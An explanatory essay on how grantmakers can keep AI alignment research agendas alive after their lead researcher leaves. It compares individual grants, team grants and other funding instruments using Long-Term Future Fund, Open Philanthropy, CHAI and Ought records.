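# How funders can keep an alignment agenda going after its lead leaves

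## What does it mean for an alignment agenda to end with its lead?

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what their designers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. Research ranges from training methods for today's language models to mathematical theories of agents that don't exist yet. The field is small. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. They are spread over several dozen lines of research, so some lines have only a handful of people and a few have perhaps one.

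An agenda is a connected programme of research questions and methods that people pursue over years. A project is smaller and usually ends with a paper or a dataset. In practice, the boundaries of an agenda are loose. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* groups work into agendas by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Some are tightly run, such as the Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. Others, such as the everyday adjustments that companies make to the language models they train, involve hundreds of people and have no leader.

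The lead is the person whose judgement sets an agenda's direction, whatever their formal title. A junior colleague who chooses the problems is the lead, even if a professor signs the grant application. Continuity means that competent people keep working on the agenda's questions after the lead leaves. An organisation can keep its name and staff without continuing the agenda, if the staff move to other questions. Work on an agenda's questions also sometimes continues after its team has closed, so the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024 does not by itself show whether work on its questions stopped.

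### How leads leave, and what leaves with them

Leads usually leave for ordinary reasons. Some take jobs at a company or in government. Paul Christiano, for example, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for theoretical alignment work, and joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Some leads stop believing the agenda can work, or can work in time. Others wear out after years on a problem that gives little feedback, fall ill, or die. Still others leave only because the funder didn't renew their grant.

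The reason a lead leaves affects how much warning the funder gets and how much the lead can help afterwards. A lead who takes another job may have weeks for a handover and may answer questions for years, within the new employer's limits. A lead who has lost faith in the agenda can explain it but will be poor at recruiting people to it. If the lead dies, there may be no handover. The funder chooses the date only when the lead leaves because the funder did not renew the grant.

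An agenda's papers remain after its lead leaves, but they mostly record what worked. The lead also knows which proofs failed, which experiments gave results too messy to publish and which objections already have answers. A successor without that knowledge will repeat some of the failures.

The sense of which problems matter is harder to pass on. In a passage reprinted by Arb Research, Abram Demski, a theorist who works on agents that modify themselves, says that over a decade he saw research partnerships begin with a common project and drift apart, until two people reached "some deep disagreement in matters of taste, which sends them down different paths". If close collaborators diverge, a stranger who inherits only the papers will probably diverge sooner. Demski describes one exception, a conversation with Scott Garrabrant, another theorist, about a talk Demski had been giving for a year.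 It affected his research in a way that similar earlier conversations had not. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that people pass on research judgement through long acquaintance, and a funder cannot arrange that in the month after a resignation.

The agenda also loses the lead's contacts and funding. A lead knows who will read a rough draft and who inside a company might run an experiment. The lead's track record also persuaded a funder to pay, and a successor has to persuade that funder again from a weaker position. A funder can't simply assign a replacement, because researchers choose for themselves what to work on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything", and a foundation offering a one-year grant has less influence over researchers than he does.

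### Four outcomes that look alike

When a lead leaves and the papers stop, an outside observer can't tell why from the lack of papers alone. The agenda may have been wrong, people may be studying its questions elsewhere, the work may be on hold, or people may have dropped it while it was still promising.

An agenda is refuted when someone shows that its central assumption is false or that its method cannot do the job. Continuing to fund it would be a waste, and the refutation is a useful result. But clear refutations are rare, and a respected team's change of mind is evidence against an agenda but well short of a refutation. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into separate, readable features, and gave that research lower priority. Yet Arb Research listed 44 outputs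 for this kind of work that year and estimated that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents were working on it. According to one critique Arb cites, the bubble has popped but the method is still promising.

An agenda is absorbed when researchers keep studying its questions as part of other work. Shard theory, an account of how a trained system's values might form out of many situation-dependent drives, has no entry of its own in the 2025 review, only a cross-reference under work on the character of language models. Alex Turner, one of its originators, now appears among Google DeepMind's researchers and under two newer agendas. It is debatable whether those agendas continue shard theory's questions or only share a researcher with it, and a funder would have to read the papers to decide.

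Anyone who judges an agenda only by its publications can easily mistake a pause in publishing for its end. Arb Research keeps a separate list of groups that it believes are otherwise active but for which it knows of no public technical safety output during the year. The list has three entries, including the "Cognitive Software" agenda of the company Conjecture.

The remaining case is an agenda that was still worth pursuing and that nobody had shown to be wrong, but that nobody took over or plans to resume. Only this outcome is plainly a loss, and it is the hardest to find in public records. Arb Research's "graveyard" of inactive work has two entries and gives no causes. One entry is "Science of Evals", research on how to evaluate AI systems properly. In the same edition, evaluation work had grown large enough to get a top-level section, so the label may have been dropped while work on many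 of its questions continued under other headings.

A funder can partly tell these cases apart by asking for evidence. A refutation should leave a proof, a counterexample or a failed experiment that others can inspect. If other researchers have taken up the questions, there should be current papers on them. If the work is paused, someone should be able to say what would restart it, and the pause should not last too long, since people forget. The lead's own account needs some discounting, because a researcher who has taken a better-paid job has a motive to say that the agenda was failing, and one who has lost a grant has a motive to say that it was thriving. Without any of this evidence, someone still has to judge whether the agenda was promising, and if only one person worked on it, there may be no independent reader who understands it well enough to do so.

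### How many agendas name only one or two people

Arb Research's review allows a rough count of the people and organisations listed under "Some names" in each entry. Excluding the profiles of AI companies, the review has 74 entries at the lowest level of heading. Counting an organisation as one name, three entries list a single name and four list two, so just under one in ten list only one or two names.

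| Entry | Names listed | Estimated full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Brainlike-AGI safety (alignment based on human social instincts) | Steve Byrnes | 1–5 |
| Tiling agents (systems that keep their goals when they modify themselves) | Abram Demski | 1–10 |
| Other corrigibility (systems that accept correction) | Jeremy Gillen | 1–10 |
| Model specs and constitutions (written rules for model behaviour) | Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith | no estimate |
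| Human inductive biases (links between human and machine learning) | Lukas Muttenthaler, Quentin Delfosse | 4 |
| Scientist AI (predictive systems without goals of their own) | Yoshua Bengio, Younesse Kaddar | 1–10 |
| Steganography evals (tests for hidden messages in model output) | Antonio Norelli, Michael Bronstein | 1–10 |

The seven exclude one further entry, on "mild optimisation", which lists no names. Raising the cut-off to three names adds five entries and brings the share to about one in six.

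The figure could be too high or too low. The people listed under "Some names" are not an agenda's full staff, and the review warns on its *Methodology* page that leaving out a researcher is not strong evidence about that researcher's relevance. Some entries make the field look more fragile than it is. Two of the four outputs listed under tiling agents come from people other than Demski. The entry on model specifications lists two people, but Anthropic and OpenAI fund that work internally, and it would probably continue if either person left.

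In other entries, dependence on one person is harder to see. The entry for natural abstractions, a theory of why different minds might arrive at the same concepts, lists five names, but John Wentworth originated the agenda and the review does not record who now sets its direction. The 2025 edition also sorts agendas more by type of solution, and less by the charisma of their leaders, than earlier editions did. This tends to place one person's programme under a broader heading, so comparing this count with one from an earlier year would mean little.

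Staffing estimates give a partial check. Four entries have an estimate of at most five full-time equivalents, and two of those (brainlike-AGI safety and human inductive biases) are already among the seven in the table. The other two are the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents with an estimated staff of three, and "aligning to context", with five. Including them gives nine thin agendas out of 74. All these numbers are based on public information and about two hours of work per entry. A commenter speaking for AE Studio, a company with its own entry, also reported that the entry had listed invented paper titles, which the review has since replaced. A fair estimate is therefore that about a tenth of the listed agendas are thin. Since these agendas are small, the share of the field's researchers who work on them is smaller still.

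### The funders and the instruments

Three funders appear repeatedly in this field's grant records. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a large grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of the charity EA Funds, relies on a small group of fund managers and makes many of its grants to individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. These rounds use the S-Process, in which several evaluators state how much they value each extra dollar to each applicant, and the funder decides how much to defer to each evaluator.

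Coefficient Giving paid for Arb Research's review, which lists it as a funder under both its old and new names. Neither name appears in the three entries that list only one person. Of these, brainlike-AGI safety lists the Astera Institute as its funder, and the other two list no funder. The learning-theoretic agenda lists three people and four funders, including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Having several funders protects an agenda if one of them withdraws, but it does not provide a new lead.

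Funders usually pay for a very small agenda with an individual grant, which covers one named person's time, generally for a year or less. The table compares it with five alternatives.

| Instrument | Who is paid | What should survive the lead | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual grant | One named researcher | Papers, and whatever notes the researcher leaves | None (the baseline) |
| Team grant | An organisation or group that employs several people on the work | Colleagues who already know the agenda | Further salaries and management |
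| Succession condition | The same recipient, under terms that say what happens to the money and the work if the lead leaves | Unspent money and a plan for using it | Negotiation, and time to keep the plan and notes current |
| Host institution | A university, research nonprofit or fiscal sponsor that employs the researcher or holds the grant | Files, accounts, a legal home for the grant and sometimes a post to refill | An overhead charge and some loss of freedom |
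| Second researcher | A person who learns the agenda well enough to continue it alone | Working knowledge and some of the lead's judgement | A second salary and the lead's teaching time |
| Paid reviewers and critics | Outside experts, for written assessments | An independent view of whether the work deserves to go on | Fees and the lead's time for replies |

A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and administers grants for a project that lacks charity status. A team grant may take the form of general support, which the recipient can spend on anything within its mission, so the funder trusts the organisation to keep the agenda going. Funders can also combine these instruments, for example by giving a host a grant with a succession condition to employ a second researcher. Unlike the other instruments, reviewers don't keep anyone working on the agenda, but they help a funder judge whether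 an inactive agenda was refuted or merely dropped.

In a hypothetical case, a theorist works alone on a mathematical alignment agenda. She has no employer and lives on a $150,000 grant that a funder renews each year. Eight months into a grant, she accepts a job at a company. The funder is left with her published papers, a folder of notes and, if the grant letter provides for it, a claim on four months of unspent money. She believes she was close to proving the main theorem, but nobody else knows the work well enough to confirm this. The funder has to decide whether to look for a successor or give the money to someone else.

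## What do grants to individual researchers do for continuity?

The theorist with the $150,000 grant is hypothetical, but many alignment researchers have lived on similar arrangements. Their work continues as long as they keep applying and a funder keeps agreeing to pay. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made many such grants and listed them publicly, awarded more than 820 grants from 2017 until it closed in 2026. They totalled just under $35 million, a mean of about $42,000. Some of that money went to organisations, including $316,000 for SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, so the typical individual probably received less than the mean.

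### From application to renewal

A researcher applied to the fund with a proposal and a budget. The fund took applications in rounds until 2021, when it began accepting them at any time (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021* payout report). A fund manager, usually someone with another job in the field, read the proposal, sometimes interviewed the applicant or consulted references, and rated the application. The fund paid if the rating met its current threshold. *April 2023*, a payout report covering the previous sixteen months, gave a median response time of 29 days (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The fund accepted 37% of all applications, and half of those that passed an initial screening.

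The manager also had to set a stipend. Oliver Habryka, one of the longest-serving managers, started from what the person could earn in industry and subtracted 30%. He wanted to pay enough that good researchers would not all go to companies, but not so much that the grants attracted people looking for easy money. He also thought self-employed researchers needed 20 to 40% more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration.

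Most grants were short. Of the 36 mid-2023 entries in the fund's public grants database that give a duration, 31 ran for six months or less. Many of the short grants paid for training, and established researchers sometimes got a year or more. A researcher who wanted to continue needed another grant. A manager, not always the one who had approved the earlier grant, then judged the new proposal against the bar at that time.

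### Where an agenda can drop out

The most obvious weak point is the gap between grants. Whether the fund approved a grant depended on its bank balance as well as on the quality of the work. In early 2019, an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led the managers to reopen applications for two weeks (Habryka, 2019, *April 2019*). At the end of 2022, donations across the field fell and the fund raised its bar for grants. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. A researcher could therefore lose a stipend even if their work was as good as before.

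By July 2023 the fund had about $990,000 in reserve and was spending roughly $1 million a month. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared even the higher bar. If one of those applicants gave up and took a job, the cause was a shortage of money, but an outsider could easily have thought the fund had judged the research to be weak. Applying to a second funder gave only partial protection, since Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022.

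The fund did bridge some gaps, but the researchers had to notice the problem and ask for help. In 2021 it paid Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, $27,819 for six months while he waited for another funder's grant. It also gave the alignment researcher Adam Shimi $17,355 when he ran short of money during an existing grant, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues described in *December 2021*.

A job offer can end a grantee's work even when the grant is likely to be renewed. Under Habryka's formula, a researcher who moves to industry gets a raise of about 43%, before counting an employer's benefits and the security of a permanent post. The grant pays for the researcher's time until a set date and does not bind them afterwards. In the second half of 2021, grantees withdrew from three approved grants worth $102,000 without taking any of the money.

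The fund could pay for a replacement when the agenda's lead was still there. David Reber had a grant to work on empirical demonstrations of ideas by Michael Cohen, an Oxford doctoral student. When Reber stopped, Cohen chose James Bernardi for the same project, and the fund paid Bernardi $28,320 for eight months. Evan Hubinger, the manager responsible, said he generally let Cohen choose his own collaborators. This worked because Cohen had stayed, and if he had left, the fund would have had nobody to choose a replacement.

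The third weak point is reporting. The fund published its reasons for making a grant, usually before most of the work had happened, but much less about what came of the work. Habryka, in *Long-Term Future Fund*, wrote that the managers lacked time for detailed write-ups in the November 2019 round, and the write-ups became shorter again as the number of grants grew. In 2021 the fund made public reports optional for grantees. Over the sixteen months to April 2023, 52 grantees, with grants totaling $1.41 million, asked for no public report.

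Grantees sent private reviews to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. A manager could learn from these whether a project had succeeded, but the published write-ups contain no request for grantees to list the failed attempts a successor would need to know about.

### Four theorists with repeated grants

The fund supported several alignment theorists more than once. The dates below are for grant rounds or reports, not payments, so they can't show how long anyone went without pay.

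| Researcher | Work | Recorded grants | Duration and spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Collman | Ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves | Grants in November 2019 and September 2020; $35,000 in July 2021 | About ten months between rounds |
| Alexander Turner | Power-seeking and side effects, later shard theory and methods for steering models | $30,000 in 2020; $30,000 in 2021; $31,500 in 2022; $115,411 for a team of five in 2023; a further $220,000 approved in 2023 | At least one a year; the 2022 grant and the $220,000 stipend each covered a year |
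| John Wentworth | Independent alignment research | $35,000 in May 2021; $50,000 in the second half of 2021, which the fund recommended to a private funder | The later grant covered six months |
| Vanessa Kosoy | The learning-theoretic agenda | About $100,000 in late 2020; $100,000 in the 2022–23 reporting period | The later grant covered half her stipend for two years |

Turner came closest to having steady support, but he moved from one subject to another while receiving it. Habryka, who evaluated the $220,000 grant, disagreed quite strongly with the direction of most of Turner's alignment research. He still thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected in directions that Habryka thought would be fruitless. That is a good reason to fund a researcher, and such funding leaves the researcher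 free to drop a bad idea. But it does little to ensure that anyone continues the earlier agenda, even when the same person keeps getting grants.

Collman's third grant shows how much can depend on work that nobody has written up. Adam Gleave, the manager, credited him with finding a new problem in debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Collman had also developed a variant that split a debater into separate agents, one of which lacked information about its own position. Gleave found the variant promising but could not fully assess it because Collman had not yet written it up in detail. If Collman had taken a job that month, the funder would have had to reconstruct the idea from an interview.

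Gleave had some hesitation about the lack of tangible output but approved the grant, saying he would give concrete results more weight at any future renewal. By 2023 neither he nor Hubinger was on the fund's list of current managers, so the fund had also lost some of its knowledge of these agendas. A new manager could read Gleave's few paragraphs but would have to reassess the work.

Kosoy had the most secure arrangement of the four. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for mathematical work on alignment, paid the other half of her stipend, and the two-year period spared her from reapplying every few months. But when Habryka evaluated the grant, he hadn't found anyone else who could explain her work to him fairly simply, so he relied on references and on her contributions to other discussions. The grant therefore protected Kosoy's time well, but the agenda still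 depended on her.

Before the fund recommended Wentworth's six months of general research to a private funder, it had paid for his independent work itself. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) listed $35,000 for that work. In the second half of 2021, the fund paid Aysajan Eziz $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth. Habryka knew little about Eziz but thought it was a good bet to have more people working with Wentworth. An apprentice might eventually be able to continue Wentworth's work, but Habryka did not give that as a reason for the grant.

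In the write-ups of Collman's third grant, Wentworth's six-month grant, Kosoy's two-year grant and Turner's 2023 stipend, the managers discuss the quality of the person and the research, but not what should happen to the work if the person stops. This isn't surprising, because the grants bought one person's time and the managers had hundreds of other applications to read. But where the work did continue, the fund had not planned for it in these write-ups.

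### What became of the early grantees

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is the best outside check on the fund's early results. It covers the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere graded 23 grants and left out another five, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding | Share of funding |
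|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Sempere described the grants' success rate as 30 to 40%. In his table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received 40% of the money. Excluding the grants with very little information, 65% of the rest did at least as well as expected. The exclusion matters because those grants received more money than any other category.

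He designed his method to be quick. He searched Google, the discussion site LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, then made a judgement, mostly without consulting other people. When he followed up on some grantees who had little online presence, he found that they had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. A productive project could therefore look like a failed one in a search. Even so, a successor would gain little from work that nobody can find.

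The grades are also weak evidence about alignment agendas in particular. The two evaluations that Sempere published concern Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, and a community centre in Moscow called Kocherga. Kocherga is one of the few cases in the record that show what happened after the money ran out. According to its organiser, the $50,000 grant kept Kocherga going until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved its events online. Theorists usually have no income comparable to the fees a community centre can charge for some of its events.

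Sempere kept the other evaluations private because he thought public criticism could hurt people who had taken reasonable risks, and because he might be wrong about them. This was considerate, but it means outsiders can't check which research projects stopped. He noticed that grantees with experience of the work they proposed did better, which favours funding people who have already shown they can do it. He did not measure whether anyone else took up the grantees' research questions.

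### The case for paying individuals

The first argument for individual grants is that they cost less. The $150,000 that supports the hypothetical theorist for a year would pay for about three and a half grants of the fund's mean size. If a funder doesn't yet know which ideas are good, it makes sense to try several before paying for staff to preserve one of them. The fund gave Turner $30,000 in 2020 and paid for a team of five around him three years later. Requiring every agenda to have a deputy from the start would have made the 2020 grant much more expensive.

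Individual grants also reach people institutions would not hire. In 2021 the fund gave Alex Flint $80,000 for independent research on optimisation, knowledge and agency. Habryka considered his work among the best by independent researchers. A university department might have wanted publications in an established field first, and a company might have wanted work useful to its products. Kosoy's agenda was too technical for her evaluator to assess directly, but the fund could support it based on references. A small grant doesn't commit the funder to a whole programme, so a manager can fund an idea that he doubts or only partly understands.

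Researchers also need answers quickly, often before a lease ends or a job offer expires. A month is quick for a foundation, but the fund did not reliably respond that fast. As of 2023, its mean response time over its whole history was 54 days. Still, a researcher could apply without first finding an employer or waiting for an institution to approve the proposal.

A grant to an individual can keep work going even if the organisation behind it fails. In 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, had an uncertain future. The fund gave JJ Hepburn $25,000 for six months so that he could continue advising early-career researchers whether or not the organisation survived. If the fund had paid the organisation instead, the work might have ended with it.

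Finally, individual grants are easy to end. The fund gave one pseudonymous researcher $14,125 for three months to build an interpretability tool, and Gleave said the work would be worth renewing if the results showed promise. If they didn't, the grant would run out. No one would be laid off, and no board would have an interest in keeping the project going. This is an advantage when most new ideas fail, but a good agenda can end just as easily if the funder runs short of money or the researcher tires of applying.

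I think these advantages outweigh the risk to continuity when an idea is new. They weaken as an agenda matures, because each renewal adds to the knowledge that only the lead has, and the next grant would fund another few months of dependence on the lead.

### The cost of paying individuals

Grants to individuals are inexpensive, but they can create legal risk and extra work for the funder. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that many of the grants its managers found most exciting also created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. His examples were grants to individuals, grants to for-profit companies, and work close to policy advocacy. Many of these took a disproportionate amount of time. Over the years, he adjusted which grants he would consider to fit what the charity could handle.

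The December 2021 report describes two grants that a charity might have had trouble making. The managers recommended Wentworth's $50,000 grant to a private funder because they feared that general research might include activities a charity couldn't support. They did the same with $60,000 for Peter Hartree, whose independent study might have been hard to justify as a public benefit. A charity can defend a narrower project more easily, but such a project may suit the research less well because an agenda lead often needs freedom to change problems as the work develops.

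The outgoing head didn't quantify the burden, and he said that most of the fund's grants were well within the charity's limits. He thought the charity's caution was reasonable, but he no longer wanted to work under it. The fund closed because its managers decided to step back, and EA Funds is now trying to simplify the process for the fund's replacement.

### Where individuals apply now

That replacement is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in August 2026 with a full-time team. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, individuals can apply at any time for grants that typically range from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. The hypothetical theorist's stipend would be at the top of the usual range. Her agenda might fit less well, because the fund mainly supports early-stage work and she would be asking for another year on an old programme.

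The fund began with about $0.9 million from its predecessor, enough for six grants of $150,000. Its managers plan to report quarterly and have promised the first report before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* lists it as a programme that donors can support but the charity has not yet evaluated.

The other main route is Lightcone Commons, a platform run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. It uses a version of the S-Process in which funders who want to support the same project share the cost. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, individuals are eligible, and the platform offers them fiscal sponsorship if their work qualifies as charitable. Some of its funders can also pay for work that isn't charitable, which might have helped with grants like Wentworth's.

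Lightcone's platform plans a round every three months and expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first. But a researcher who missed the first deadline, on 22 August 2026, could expect to wait until around 22 January 2027 for an answer. Lightcone lets selected grantmakers pay small sums immediately and recover the money if the next round supports the project, though it limited this option in the first round.

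Evaluators in Lightcone Commons can share their comments with other evaluators and funders, and Lightcone plans to keep past comments available in later rounds. This could preserve more of the funder's knowledge than relying on one manager's memory. Lightcone Commons has completed its first round and published a report on the results, but it is too early to know how it will treat researchers who return for renewal.

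Smaller projects can also seek funding through grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety funding opportunities. It opened a $1 million round in summer 2026, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. The largest grant would cover four months for the theorist on $150,000 a year.

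## Does funding a team keep an agenda going?

A team grant should protect an agenda better than an individual grant. Suppose the theorist on $150,000 a year had worked in a group of three. When she left for a company, her two colleagues, who had seen her proofs fail, would still have had salaries and access to her notes. Their organisation could also have advertised her job, which a funder paying a lone researcher cannot do.

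As an invented example, suppose each researcher has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, nobody who leaves is replaced, and any one researcher could carry on alone. An agenda with one researcher has a 51% chance of still having someone after three years. With three researchers who decide independently whether to leave, the chance is 88%. The team costs three times as much, or $450,000 a year at the theorist's rate, before management costs.

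Real teams probably do worse, because colleagues often leave together, for example when the employer closes the group, the funder withdraws, or the lead takes everyone to a new organisation. If there is also a 10% chance each year that the whole group leaves at once, the three-person team's chance falls to 64%. The calculation also assumes that every colleague has learned what the lead knows and wants to continue the work, which may not be true even after years at the same employer.

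### What inventors lose when a collaborator dies

Economists have measured how much close colleagues depend on one another, though they studied inventors rather than alignment researchers. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used tax and patent records on more than 750,000 US inventors from 1996 to 2012. They studied inventors who died at 60 or younger, since an early death usually ends a collaboration for reasons unrelated to how well it was going. They matched each of 4,714 such inventors with one who had not died but had the same birth year and number of patent applications, and assigned the match a "placebo" death in the same year as the real one.

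They then compared the 14,150 surviving co-inventors with 13,350 co-inventors of the placebo group. This difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in the comparison group's results from the change in the survivors' results over the same years. Eight years after the death, the survivors' total earnings were 4% lower than they would otherwise have been. Their citation-weighted patents, a measure that divides each patent's later citations among its inventors, were 15% lower.

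The loss came mainly from the end of a close working relationship. It was larger for people who had collaborated more with the inventor who died, and much smaller when Jaravel and colleagues excluded patents the pair had filed together. They also ruled out disruption of the firm as the explanation by examining coworkers who had never patented with the inventor, in firms with fewer than 2,000 employees.

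A 15% loss means the survivors kept most of their output, but the study didn't measure whether they stayed on the same line of work. A survivor who dropped the shared work and did equally well in another field would have shown no loss, even though a funder trying to keep an alignment agenda going would consider that a failure.

The more useful finding is that the value of working together grew over several joint projects. The data did not fit the idea that some pairs simply suit each other from the start. This favours long grants to people who work on the same problems. It also means that a funder who counts staff can overestimate how well the agenda is protected against the lead's departure. The number of people who have done substantial work with the lead is a better guide.

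Patenting is fairly different from alignment theory. An inventor at a company usually works towards a product, and managers can assign someone else to finish it. A theorist may spend a year on definitions that only two colleagues understand, and nobody can order those colleagues to continue the work. Jaravel and colleagues also found that the deaths of unusually high-achieving inventors had important effects, although these did not drive the average. An agenda's lead may resemble those inventors more than the typical one, so the average could understate the damage. However, a lead who only changes jobs can help with a handover. The study is good evidence that shared experience is hard to replace, but funders should not use its 15% figure when budgeting for alignment theory.

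### What Open Philanthropy offered to teams

Even colleagues who know the agenda well may choose to work on something else, and general support allows this. The organisation can use the money to cover rent, raise salaries to keep staff, or hire people before it has a specific project for them. It can also replace a departed lead with someone who has different interests, and the funder would have no grounds to complain.

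Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered funding for expenses ranging from computing bills to new organisations. The funder expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, in grants typically of $50,000 to $5 million. The right-hand column below is an inference from the terms, not the funder's own description.

| Grant type | What it paid for | What would remain if the lead left |
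|---|---|---|
| Research expenses | Access to AI models, cloud computing, human data and similar costs | Results and data, but no staff |
| Discrete project | Salaries and expenses for one project, typically lasting half a year to two years | Any collaborators, until the project ended |
| Academic start-up package | A new lab for a new faculty member or someone seeking a faculty job | Students and staff, if the university kept them |
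| Existing research nonprofit | General support | An employer that could choose another subject |
| New research nonprofit or team | The start of an organisation, or of a new team inside an existing one | Whatever the founder had built so far |

New organisations and teams faced more checks and a higher bar than other applicants. This is reasonable, since they have no record to examine, but it makes it harder for a one-person agenda to become a team. The theorist would also have had difficulty because Open Philanthropy set a high bar for some of its 21 listed research areas, including conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

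Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for a 300-word expression of interest, then invited some of them to describe their research plans, organisational structure, timeline and budget. Its published list did not include a succession plan. It even encouraged people who thought they might go into industry instead to apply for money to start a university lab. This was only an invitation to send the short form, not an offer to fund a lab whose founder planned to leave, but it shows how uncertain a lead's plans can be when a funder first considers a grant.

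Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) closed in April 2025, apart from a three-month grace period. The funder has since published much more about the size and speed of its giving than about what happens to agendas. Its update *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The update does not report how many teams from the 2025 call are still working on the questions they proposed.

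Its examples are mostly large organisations. Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for work on controlling potentially untrustworthy AI systems, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, has a three-year, $68 million renewal. Coefficient Giving has also started Project Tailwind to find and fund founders of new AI safety organisations.

A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Teams wait less as a result, but fewer people at the funder may know why it backed them. If the investigator leaves, the funder loses part of its knowledge of the agenda, as the Long-Term Future Fund did when its managers changed.

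Individuals can still get money from Coefficient Giving. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, the funder's open call for building the field's capacity offers support ranging from small grants for individuals to multi-year grants for organisations, with an average of around $300,000. But in at least one of its calls, Coefficient Giving prefers nonprofits and sets a higher bar for people who apply on their own. A lone researcher who joins an organisation may therefore find it easier to get funding, even if the organisation adds nobody who could take over the work.

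### A university centre with long grants

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, is an example of a funder supporting a team for many years. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, the launch grant was $5,555,550 over five years. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led the centre. He expected it to spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year, so the grant would cover more than half of that.

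Open Philanthropy's reasons depended heavily on Russell. It knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI, and it considered support for his work valuable in itself. It hoped long-term funding would help him recruit. The grant page listed seven co-investigators and collaborators at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. All seven were professors and could have kept working if Russell had left, but they also had their own research programmes to return to.

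The grant page has no term covering Russell's departure. It records a forecast of a 50% chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of the funder's technical advisers. This was a sensible test of whether the centre had become established. But the forecast could have come true under a new director with a different agenda, so the funder would have learned little from it about continuity.

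Smaller grants paid for people around the lead. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. Open Philanthropy also recommended $705,000 over two years to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that worked with CHAI and hired machine learning researchers. Students and postdocs can learn a lot from a lead, but most soon need jobs elsewhere.

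In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, more than double the original rate. Two five-year grants gave the centre far more security than a researcher gets from applying every six months. But Russell still led the centre at the time of the renewal, so the history up to then does not show what his colleagues would have done without him.

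### Ought kept its founder but changed its work

Ought, a nonprofit founded by former Stanford researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller, studied factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into small parts that people or AI systems can answer separately. The hope was that humans could keep control of reasoning too long for any one person to follow. Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $525,000 in 2018, $1 million over two years in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020, according to its *Ought — General Support (2020)*. All three grants, about $3.1 million in total, were for general support. Other funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given nearly $800,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry on Ought.

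Open Philanthropy based its first grant to Ought partly on the judgement of Paul Christiano, then one of its technical advisers, who also made a grant of his own. Open Philanthropy liked Stuhlmüller's flexible plan and expected him to notice problems and adjust. Ought planned to hire up to four people, probably a web developer, a research engineer, an operations manager and another researcher. Hiring all four would have added only one researcher, plus an engineer working close to the research.

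Daniel Dewey, the programme officer responsible, planned to call Stuhlmüller once a year and read any new results. He would ask about hiring, research and testing, whether other researchers were building on the work, and whether any significant plans had changed. These were good questions for a funder concerned about continuity, but Stuhlmüller would be answering them, and the plan included no separate conversations with his staff. Dewey expected to lean strongly towards renewal if the research looked impressive.

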